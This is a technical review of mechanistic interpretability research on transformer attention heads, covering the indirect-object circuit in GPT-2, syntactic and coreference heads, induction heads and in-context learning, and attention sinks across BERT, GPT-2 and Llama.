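In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research started from a task instead of a grammatical parse. The smallest GPT-2 had to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The average gap in scores was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The figures may not conflict, because Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as correct even if a third word scored higher than both names.

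One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 does this by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run along a single route, for example only where it feeds into the queries of a particular later head. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank, that route contributed to the answer. Using this method, which they call path patching, they identified 26 heads in seven classes.

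| Class | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Information about the preceding name |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | The position of the earlier copy |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | The position of the earlier copy |
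| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | The second "John" | A signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | A higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | A lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover heads | The final "to" | Varies | A higher score for "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the rest of the circuit has to make them attend to the right one. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads record the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) copy this information to the final "to", where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

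The information from the duplicate-token and induction heads is mostly about the repeated name's position. When Wang and colleagues altered this position information, the effect was at least 88% as large as that of disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but leaving it in the same place had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting those heads.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserves information about grammar but removes information about which name was repeated. The circuit alone kept 87% of the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, which makes the result less conclusive.

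Removing all the name movers from the model reduced the gap by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues also compared the effects of removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The effects were similar for random sets of heads, but by searching deliberately they found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. So the circuit leaves out something that the model can use. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, although GPT-2 can't do the task when all but the first are removed.

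### How well the two sets of heads match

BERT's head 5-4 and the duplicate-token heads are the closest match. Both attend from a later mention of a person to an earlier one, and they would look alike on a text that simply repeats a name. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) discusses BERT's coreference head together with the circuit that contains the duplicate-token heads.

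Duplicate-token heads also respond to repeated tokens in random sequences. They detect repeats of the same token, whereas BERT's head 5-4 can also connect a pronoun to a name. They are less like head 5-4 than like the rule in Clark's comparison that chooses a mention with the same main word.

The other classes match only loosely. No grammatical relation links the final "to" with the earlier "Mary", so Clark's test would not identify a name mover. Wang and colleagues defined these heads by their part in a task, and the task does not depend much on grammar. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, although the grammar of the final clause had not changed. The closest thing to a syntactic head in the circuit is a backup head that seems to track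 the subjects of clauses.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) later found a better counterpart to head 5-4. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, they studied decoders from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families on sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a natural continuation. Replacing "sister" with "bike" makes "them" unlikely. Using path patching and attention patterns, they found three groups of heads. In the first, words that refer to the same person attend to each other, such as "he" to "John". The second identifies the people who form a plural. The third attends to those people at the final word and raises the pronoun's score. The first group does what head 5-4 does, and the third resembles the name movers.

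In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), removing a small set of heads that copy whole words as concepts sharply reduced the accuracy of pronoun choice, while removing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. This is good causal evidence that particular heads matter for reference.

### Recent tests of syntactic heads

The evidence for grammar is weaker. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) re-examined the four subject-verb heads in the smallest GPT-2. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is", each with one continuation that suits the subject ("amused") and one that suits the other noun ("dusty"). At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "window". If the model uses these heads to identify the subject, it should now prefer "dusty".

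They measured the preference for the subject as

σ = (P − P_window) / (P_woman − P_window)

P is the probability of "amused" when the model must choose between the two continuations. P_woman and P_window are this probability after "The woman is" and "The window is". A σ of 1 means the model treats "woman" as the subject, and a σ of 0 means it treats "window" as the subject.

The average σ fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still clearly favoured the real subject. Timkey and Linzen compared the four syntactic heads with random sets of four other heads, resampling the sentences and the random sets many times. Measured by σ, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of the samples, too often to conclude that the syntactic heads are special. On a second measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words, they had the larger effect in 3.5% of the samples, below the 5% threshold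 Timkey and Linzen used.

Other heads may carry the same information, or the four heads may have mattered only early in training. The intervention also changed attention only at the verb, so it could not remove information already passed on from earlier words. The result still shows that a head can track subjects reliably without the model depending on it.

Research on larger decoders has mostly looked for heads that affect grammatical behaviour, whether or not those heads attend along grammatical links. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined translation in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. French usually puts the adjective after the noun, while Dutch puts it before. Copying one head's output from a run translating into Dutch to a run translating into French made the model favour Dutch word order, with little shift towards Dutch words. This head was in layer 14 of Llama 3 and layer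 15 of Aya Expanse. In mGPT, a smaller multilingual model, the most sensitive head affected word order and language together.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) scores every attention head on whether it helps a task, hurts it or makes no difference, and its tests included a set of syntax questions. Removing the heads scored as most helpful lowered performance, and removing those scored as most harmful raised it. The scores show which heads are useful but not what those heads track.

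*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off attention heads and feed-forward layers one at a time while a model carried out grammatical transformations of sentences. The feed-forward layers accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. Studying only attention heads would therefore miss much of how that model handles grammar.

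## Induction heads and how attention heads work together

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Dursley" and a later name begins with "Durs", the head raises the score of "ley" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small decoder models in 2021. NLP researchers had been describing attention heads for three years by then but had not reported this kind. Induction heads are the main finding about attention heads that only the circuits community made, and it made that finding by asking how one head's output affects another.

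### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues studied decoders with one or two layers and no feed-forward layers. They combined each head's four matrices into two, one for each of its separable jobs:

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ (where the head attends)

W_OV = W_V W_O (what the head adds when it attends there)

If we ignore position, each residual vector entering the first layer is a token's embedding. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one row per token, and U the output embedding matrix, with one column per token. Then E W_QK Eᵀ is a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token, and E W_OV U is a table of how much attending to a token raises the score of each possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

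These tables imply that a head that raises the scores of correct phrases can also raise the scores of wrong ones. For example, if a head attends from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and so raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it adds for "keep" doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in one-layer models.

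In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads receive a residual stream that already contains the first-layer heads' outputs. An earlier head can affect a later one by contributing to its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q-composition and K-composition change where the later head attends. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads use Q-composition to steer the name movers away from "John". V-composition changes what the later head moves. For example, two previous-token heads in a row can carry information forward by two tokens, so the pair acts like an extra head. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed most closely, removing the effects of V-composition made little difference to the predictions.

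### An induction head step by step

In the example text "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs", the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". The current token is the last "urs".

| Position | Token | Token that the previous-token head copies in | Match with "urs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | – | No |
| 2 | D | Mr | No |
| 3 | urs | D | No |
| 4 | ley | urs | Yes |
| 5 | and | ley | No |
| 6 | Mrs | and | No |
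| 7 | D | Mrs | No |
| 8 | urs | D | No |

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token to the residual stream of the next one. Position 4 now holds both "ley" and the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 8 from the current token, "urs".
3. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head added, so every key is shifted by one place. The key at position 4 represents "urs".
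4. The query matches that key, and the head attends to position 4.
5. The head's W_OV copies the token found there, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

The match in step 4 comes from a single term of the attention score:

tᵢ W_QK (tⱼ₋₁ P)ᵀ

Here *t* is a token's embedding and P is the W_OV of the previous-token head. The term is large when the token before position *j* matches the current token. A single first-layer head can't do this because its score depends only on the two tokens it compares. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "ley" and the second "urs" share no information until an earlier layer has moved some. If the current token has no earlier copy, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing.

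GPT-2 seems to have a second method. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position vector to the current token. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift the position forward by one and attends to the resulting position. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained can't use this method, because they keep position information out of the residual stream.

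### Testing the mechanism

When Elhage and colleagues gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right places. Knowledge of which words usually go together can't explain this, since the model had never seen such text.

They also checked the weights. If a head copies, the matrix E W_OV U should tend to map tokens to themselves, and its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises its own score. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both for copying and for the matching term in step 4.

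Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Attended token | Effect on score of token 1 | Effect on score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Token 2 | −2 | 4 |

Both eigenvalues of this matrix are positive (1 and 2), but attending to token 1 lowers token 1's own score, so the measure shows copying only on average.

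One of their diagrams was wrong. It showed how strongly each first-layer head feeds each second-layer head, which for K-composition they meant to measure as

‖W_QK Pᵀ‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖P‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. To save time, their software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. That is harmless when computing eigenvalues but changes this norm. The original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. In the corrected one, the previous-token head is still just as important, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

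Later tests confirmed that the five steps above are a real part of what the model does, but far from all of it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced heads' attention weights with idealised versions in similar two-layer models. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of what the previous-token head contributed to the predictions. A simple matching rule recovered about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and also matching the two preceding tokens added another 10%. In another two-layer model, keeping only the induction heads' inputs from those five steps preserved 35% of the heads' benefit. Allowing for the last three tokens and several other first-layer heads raised this to 86%.

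### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its context to improve its predictions, without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most of this ability, even in large models. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th.

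Large models are too complicated for the weight analysis above, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and its output must raise the attended token's score.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 decoders through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. One-layer models formed no induction heads and developed little of this difference. The timing is less precise for the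 larger models because the researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each.

Two things that appear together need not be cause and effect, so they also intervened. In one experiment, they let each head mix every token's key with the key before it:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tested a modified transformer in which each head's key mixes the current token's key with the previous token's, weighted by a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. The key can then carry information about the previous token without a previous-token head. With this change, even one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The paper also reports an experiment that removed heads one at a time from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction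 heads.

All these interventions were on models with at most six layers. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

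"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that met the definition of an induction head also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines in a made-up classification task. These examples make the broad hypothesis plausible, but they cover only a few selected heads and don't show how much the model depends on those heads.

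### Which heads carry few-shot learning

In-context learning usually means few-shot learning, where a prompt gives a few worked examples and then a new question. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, directly tested the role of induction heads in few-shot learning in two much larger models. In one task, the models saw ten labelled letter sequences and had to say whether a new one repeated, like "X H X H", or was random. Guessing would score about 50%.

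| Intervention | Llama 3 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Remove the top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block only the induction pattern in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Remove a random 3% of heads from the same layers | 79.7% | 84.1% |

The most informative result is in the fourth row, where Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama, this did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2 it did more, so the attention pattern itself seems to matter. Results varied more on ordinary language tasks. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of induction heads cut the benefit of the examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads, but on hate speech detection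 the induction heads were no more important than random ones.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that much of in-context learning depends on function vector heads, which differ from induction heads. A function vector head produces an output that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over correct examples of a task and inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the right answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

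Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score in 12 decoder models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of heads, so removing many induction heads also removes some function vector heads. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy severely.

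On Olsson's measure, by contrast, removing induction heads mattered more than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because predicting the 500th token of a web page and learning a task from ten examples are different abilities. Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for the overlap, so function vector heads may explain part of their result. How large a part is unknown, because Yin and Steinhardt didn't test the same two models.

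The two types may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started with high induction scores, while no induction head had started as a function vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the function vector mechanism, but they didn't test what happens without it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trains models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters on a signal that leaves out tokens induction could predict. This suppresses copying and makes it possible to study more abstract in-context learning.

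Other recent work divides induction heads more finely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Translation depends on the heads that copy meaning. Removing the token-copying heads makes models paraphrase text they would otherwise repeat exactly. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a line of Shakespeare repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest copy, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled one copy, some heads hardly attended to it, perhaps because those heads match several preceding tokens instead of one.

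Any single induction head may matter little. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest one from each of eight small models. Copying became significantly worse in three of them, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family, and removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth harmed copying as much or more. Models also form fewer induction heads when they have another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models of 1.7 billion parameters with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models and developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in the ordinary models.

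### Why studies of BERT didn't find them

Most studies of BERT scored each head separately. That can reveal a previous-token head, but not that a later head needs its output.

The test material also made induction hard to detect. A single newspaper sentence rarely repeats a phrase, and without a repeat an induction head attends to the first token. The labels came from linguistics, which has no name for the relation between a word and the word that followed its previous occurrence. Clark's coreference test would have counted induction as an error, because the head attends one position past the earlier mention.

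BERT's training task is also part of the reason studies of BERT didn't identify induction heads, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 has induction heads and Vig and Belinkov's study of its attention didn't identify them either. Olsson and colleagues point out that NLP researchers had long seen something similar in translation models, whose decoders often attend to the source word they are about to translate.

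### Induction in models that fill in blanks

An induction head in BERT would have to work differently. To predict a masked "ley", the head would have to attend to another "ley", not to the token after that one. It also couldn't use the current token as its query, because every masked position holds the same mask symbol.

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, looked for such heads in masked diffusion models. Like BERT, these models attend in both directions and learn to fill in masked tokens, but the share of masked tokens varies during training. Catruna and Radoi trained small versions without feed-forward layers, then masked tokens in random sequences that occurred twice. In two-layer models, the repetition raised the log probability of the right token by 4.13 nats (a factor of about 62 in probability) when the other copy came earlier and by 4.07 nats when it came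 later. One-layer models gained almost nothing.

The mechanism starts in the first layer, where a previous-token head and a next-token head bring information about the neighbouring tokens to every position, including the masked one. Second-layer heads match this information between the mask and the other copy, so they need Q-composition as well as K-composition. In the two-layer models that Catruna and Radoi studied, removing the main previous-token head took away 2.1 to 2.5 nats out of 3.5 to 3.9, and removing the main next-token head took away 1.6 to 2.1. When the two neighbours pointed to different answers, the models gave both answers nearly equal probability.

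This suggests a use for BERT's next-token heads. Most of BERT's neighbour heads are in its first half, where they would have to be to form a circuit like this. But Catruna and Radoi didn't test BERT, and their models were far smaller and had no feed-forward layers. One could run the same experiment on BERT by masking one token in a repeated random sequence, measuring which heads attend to its copy, and removing the neighbour heads to see whether that attention disappears.

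## Attention to tokens that carry no content

When the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing. Many other heads similarly put most of their attention on a separator, a full stop or the first token, whatever the text is about.

Researchers repeatedly found attention directed at tokens that carry no content. In 2018, Raganato and Tiedemann saw translation encoders attend to the end of the sentence, and the vertical class of attention maps that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT shows the same pattern. By 2023 the pattern had at least three names.

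### BERT and the separator

Clark and colleagues measured how much of BERT's attention goes to different kinds of token. In layers 6 to 10, more than half went to [SEP]. Most of their texts were 128 tokens long and contained two [SEP] tokens, which would together have received about 1.6% of the attention if it were spread evenly.

The token that attention heads favour changes with depth, from [CLS] in early layers to [SEP] in middle layers, and then to full stops and commas in deep layers. All of these are reliably available, because every input contains [CLS] and [SEP], training never masks them, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". A separately trained, lower-case version of BERT shows a similar pattern, so it isn't an accident of one training run.

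Clark and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that [SEP] collects information about its stretch of text, which other heads then pick up. The other was that attending to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmers' term for an instruction that has no effect. They favoured the no-op for three reasons:

- To collect information about a stretch of text, [SEP] would have to attend to many of its words. In fact, more than 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].
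- Heads with a known function attend to [SEP] when that function doesn't apply. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP].
- Small changes in the attention to [SEP] barely affect BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues calculated the gradient of the fill-in-the-blank loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] are very small.

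The gradient result describes what happens when one attention weight changes and the others stay fixed. In the model itself, any attention taken away from [SEP] has to go to other tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT could work without [SEP], even though [SEP] contributes little to BERT.

### Multiplying the weight by what it moves

High attention to [SEP] could have little effect if the vector that the head takes from [SEP] is very short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this directly. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of f(xⱼ), which is token *j*'s vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. The result, a(i, j) ‖f(xⱼ)‖, is the amount that the head moves from token *j*. Suppose a head attends to two tokens:

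| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "bought" | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |

[SEP] receives four times as much attention weight as "bought" but contributes only one-fifth as much, so a plot of attention weights would misleadingly suggest that [SEP] matters more.

Short vectors would also account for Clark's small gradients. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at token *i*, the gradient with respect to a single attention weight is

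∂L/∂a(i, j) = g · f(xⱼ)

which is close to zero whenever f(xⱼ) is.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 of the texts Clark had used. [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas received attention weights as high as Clark had reported, but their contributions were generally small. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so the more attention [SEP] received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

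Most of the shortening happens inside the heads. BERT's layer normalisation keeps the incoming vectors fairly similar in length, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the mean. After the heads' matrices transform them, the figure is 22%.

The same mechanism also reduces the contribution of common words. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation fell only to 0.69 when Kobayashi and colleagues left out special tokens and punctuation. Attention weights had almost no correlation with word frequency (0.06), so a study of weights alone would miss the effect.

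They found the same combination of high weight and short vector in a German–English translation model, this time for the end-of-sentence token. They also checked their measure against human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer, picking the source word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, while picking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%.

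The measure records the length of a contribution but not its direction. It can therefore miss that two long contributions cancel each other out, or that a short one matters because a later layer is sensitive to its direction. Still, it came close to measuring the no-op in BERT, which had previously been only a plausible guess.

### The first token in decoders

In 2019, Vig and Belinkov found much the same behaviour in GPT-2, which has no [SEP] between stretches of text. Over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, 57% of the smallest GPT-2's attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Heads in the initial layers gave the first token little attention.

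Some of the attention to the first token is unavoidable, because early positions in a decoder have few tokens to attend to. In a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average in the data, evenly spread attention would give the first token 14% of the total, a quarter of the actual figure.

Vig and Belinkov concluded that tokens attend to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere is relevant. They called this null attention and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative. They didn't measure value vectors, so they had less evidence that this attention is a no-op than Clark and Kobayashi had for BERT. But they did show the default in head 6 of layer 8, which links items in a list. One coordinate of that head's queries and keys helps direct attention to the first token instead.

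The first token in a decoder such as GPT-2 can attend only to itself, so it can't collect information about the text that follows. Clark's first explanation is therefore impossible for GPT-2, though it remains possible for BERT. GPT-2's first token could still pass on a fixed vector that later layers use.

Elhage and colleagues reached the same interpretation while studying small decoders in 2021. In their diagrams, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended token, citing Kobayashi for this approach. They explained that heads, most clearly induction heads, sometimes attend to certain tokens as a "default or resting position" when no token matches the pattern they respond to, and that the value vectors at these default tokens are small.

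The two measures differ slightly. Elhage and colleagues used the length of the value vector itself, while Kobayashi and colleagues used its length after multiplication by the output matrix, which can stretch or shrink it. Elhage and colleagues gave no numbers, because they needed the weighting only to make their diagrams readable.

### Attention sinks

The current name, "attention sinks", comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which addressed the engineering problem of running language models on text of unlimited length, such as a day-long conversation. A decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid computing them again, so the cache grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but the model's predictions collapsed when the first tokens dropped out of the cache.

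Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with three caches, each holding 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
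| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Keeping four tokens from the start of the book was enough to restore the model's performance, and putting four line breaks in their place worked almost as well. The position of these tokens therefore matters far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

Models differ in how much they depend on the first tokens. Without the first four, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,359.95 in Llama 2 7B and from 14.99 to 460.29 in MPT-7B, but only from 12.09 to 21.62 in Pythia 12B and from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon 7B. Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens, though one was enough for three of these four models.

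With four sink tokens in the cache, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens, but the models still could not use text that had left the cache. In a test with a cache of 2,048 tokens, a version of Llama 2 7B answered 75.3% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 tokens back.

The collapse and the near-zero gradients in BERT are both consistent with the no-op explanation, although they may seem to contradict each other. In the example above, [SEP] contributes only 0.08. If it is removed, the softmax raises the weight on "bought" from 0.20 to 1, and the contribution of "bought" rises from 0.40 to 2. In Llama 2 7B, the first token often received more than half of the attention from a token 4,096 places into the text, in every layer except the lowest two. In such cases, removing the first token would more than double the remaining weights in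 many heads at once.

Xiao and colleagues also looked at BERT's attention on a single sentence and saw high attention to [SEP] in most layers. They suggested that attention sinks are common to all transformers and attributed them to the softmax, which forces a head to put its surplus attention somewhere.

| Study | Model | Token | Measurement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | [SEP] | Over half of attention in layers 6–10, with very small gradients | No-op |
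| Vig and Belinkov | Smallest GPT-2 | First token | 57% of attention on average | Null attention, a default when nothing is relevant |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | BERT and a translation model | Special tokens, full stops and commas | High weights on short vectors | Support for the no-op |
| Elhage and colleagues | Two-layer decoder | Start token | Small value vectors, without figures | Default or resting position |
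| Xiao and colleagues | Llama 2, MPT, Pythia and Falcon | First few tokens | Perplexity with and without them | Attention sink for surplus attention |

The interpretations are nearly the same, but the evidence differs in kind. Only Xiao and colleagues showed that a model breaks when the token is missing, and only Kobayashi and colleagues measured how little the token contributes to a head's output.

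Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 studies of sinks in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and noted that researchers had examined the behaviour in BERT long before it became prominent in large language models. Definitions still vary. One criterion in their survey counts a token as a sink if it receives far more attention than the average token, with a threshold that can be as high as 1,000 times the average. Each token gives out a total attention of one, so the average token also receives one. No token in Clark's 128-token texts could receive more than 128 times the average, so BERT's [SEP] could not have met the 1,000-times threshold there.

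### Whether these heads really do nothing

The same attention pattern can arise for different reasons. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared two possibilities close to Clark's. In one, the head does nothing, and in the other, called broadcast, the sink passes the same useful vector to many tokens.

They proved that the first possibility requires a short vector. Suppose a head gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to one token, its output is no longer than δ, and no transformed vector is longer than V. Then the sink's transformed vector satisfies

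‖f(x_sink)‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 2, the vector's length can be at most 0.21, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel out a longer one.

Fesser and colleagues then examined vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and found both kinds of sink in the same model. In one group of heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, the sink's value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. In the other group, mostly in deeper layers, the value vectors had normal lengths, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every token.

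Interventions confirmed the difference between the two kinds of sink. For the first kind, setting the value vector to zero changed little, but replacing it with an ordinary token's vector or blocking attention to the sink was disruptive, as expected of a no-op. Removing the contribution of broadcast sinks did have an effect. Language models may not have the same mixture of sinks, but the result means that high attention to an uninformative token isn't enough to establish a no-op.

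Experiments that remove whole heads from language models mostly support the idea that a head does little when it attends mainly to tokens that carry no content. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed single heads from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Removing heads that attended mostly to the first token made almost no difference. Removing other heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

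Removing many such heads together did more harm. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B by 25%, starting with the heads that attended most to the first token, average accuracy on a set of tasks fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

One reason may be that a head can be inactive on one kind of text and active on another. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code but dormant on ordinary text. Both resemble BERT's head 8-10. A multiple-choice test might never activate the Llama head, so the head could look useless.

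*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) offers counter-evidence from models that handle several kinds of input, such as sound and video. Among heads with similarly high attention to sinks, removing some improved performance and removing others reduced it. The paper takes this as a sign that the sinks' value vectors carry information. That is possible, but the attention these heads give to other tokens could also explain the difference. In the example with [SEP] and "bought", a head with 80% of its attention on [SEP] still takes most of its output from "bought".

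The behaviour persists in recent models. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads still attend to the first token, and that some kept doing so after the developers added a learned sink to replace it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports the same for DeepSeek-V4. The latter paper recommends identifying sinks by a high attention weight together with a short value vector, which is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT six years earlier.

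## What produces attention sinks and what happens without them

An attention sink gives a softmax head somewhere to put its attention weight when the head has no useful information to add. Sinks develop during training, and in most models they involve activations thousands of times larger than the surrounding ones.

### The score a sink needs

Suppose a head can attend to a sink and to 1,000 other tokens, each with a score of 0. If the sink has score *s*, its weight is

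exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1,000)

For a weight of 0.9, exp(s) has to be 9,000, so *s* is about 9.1. A weight of 0.99 requires a score of 11.5. With 100,000 other tokens, a weight of 0.9 requires a score of 13.7. No finite score gives a weight of exactly 1.

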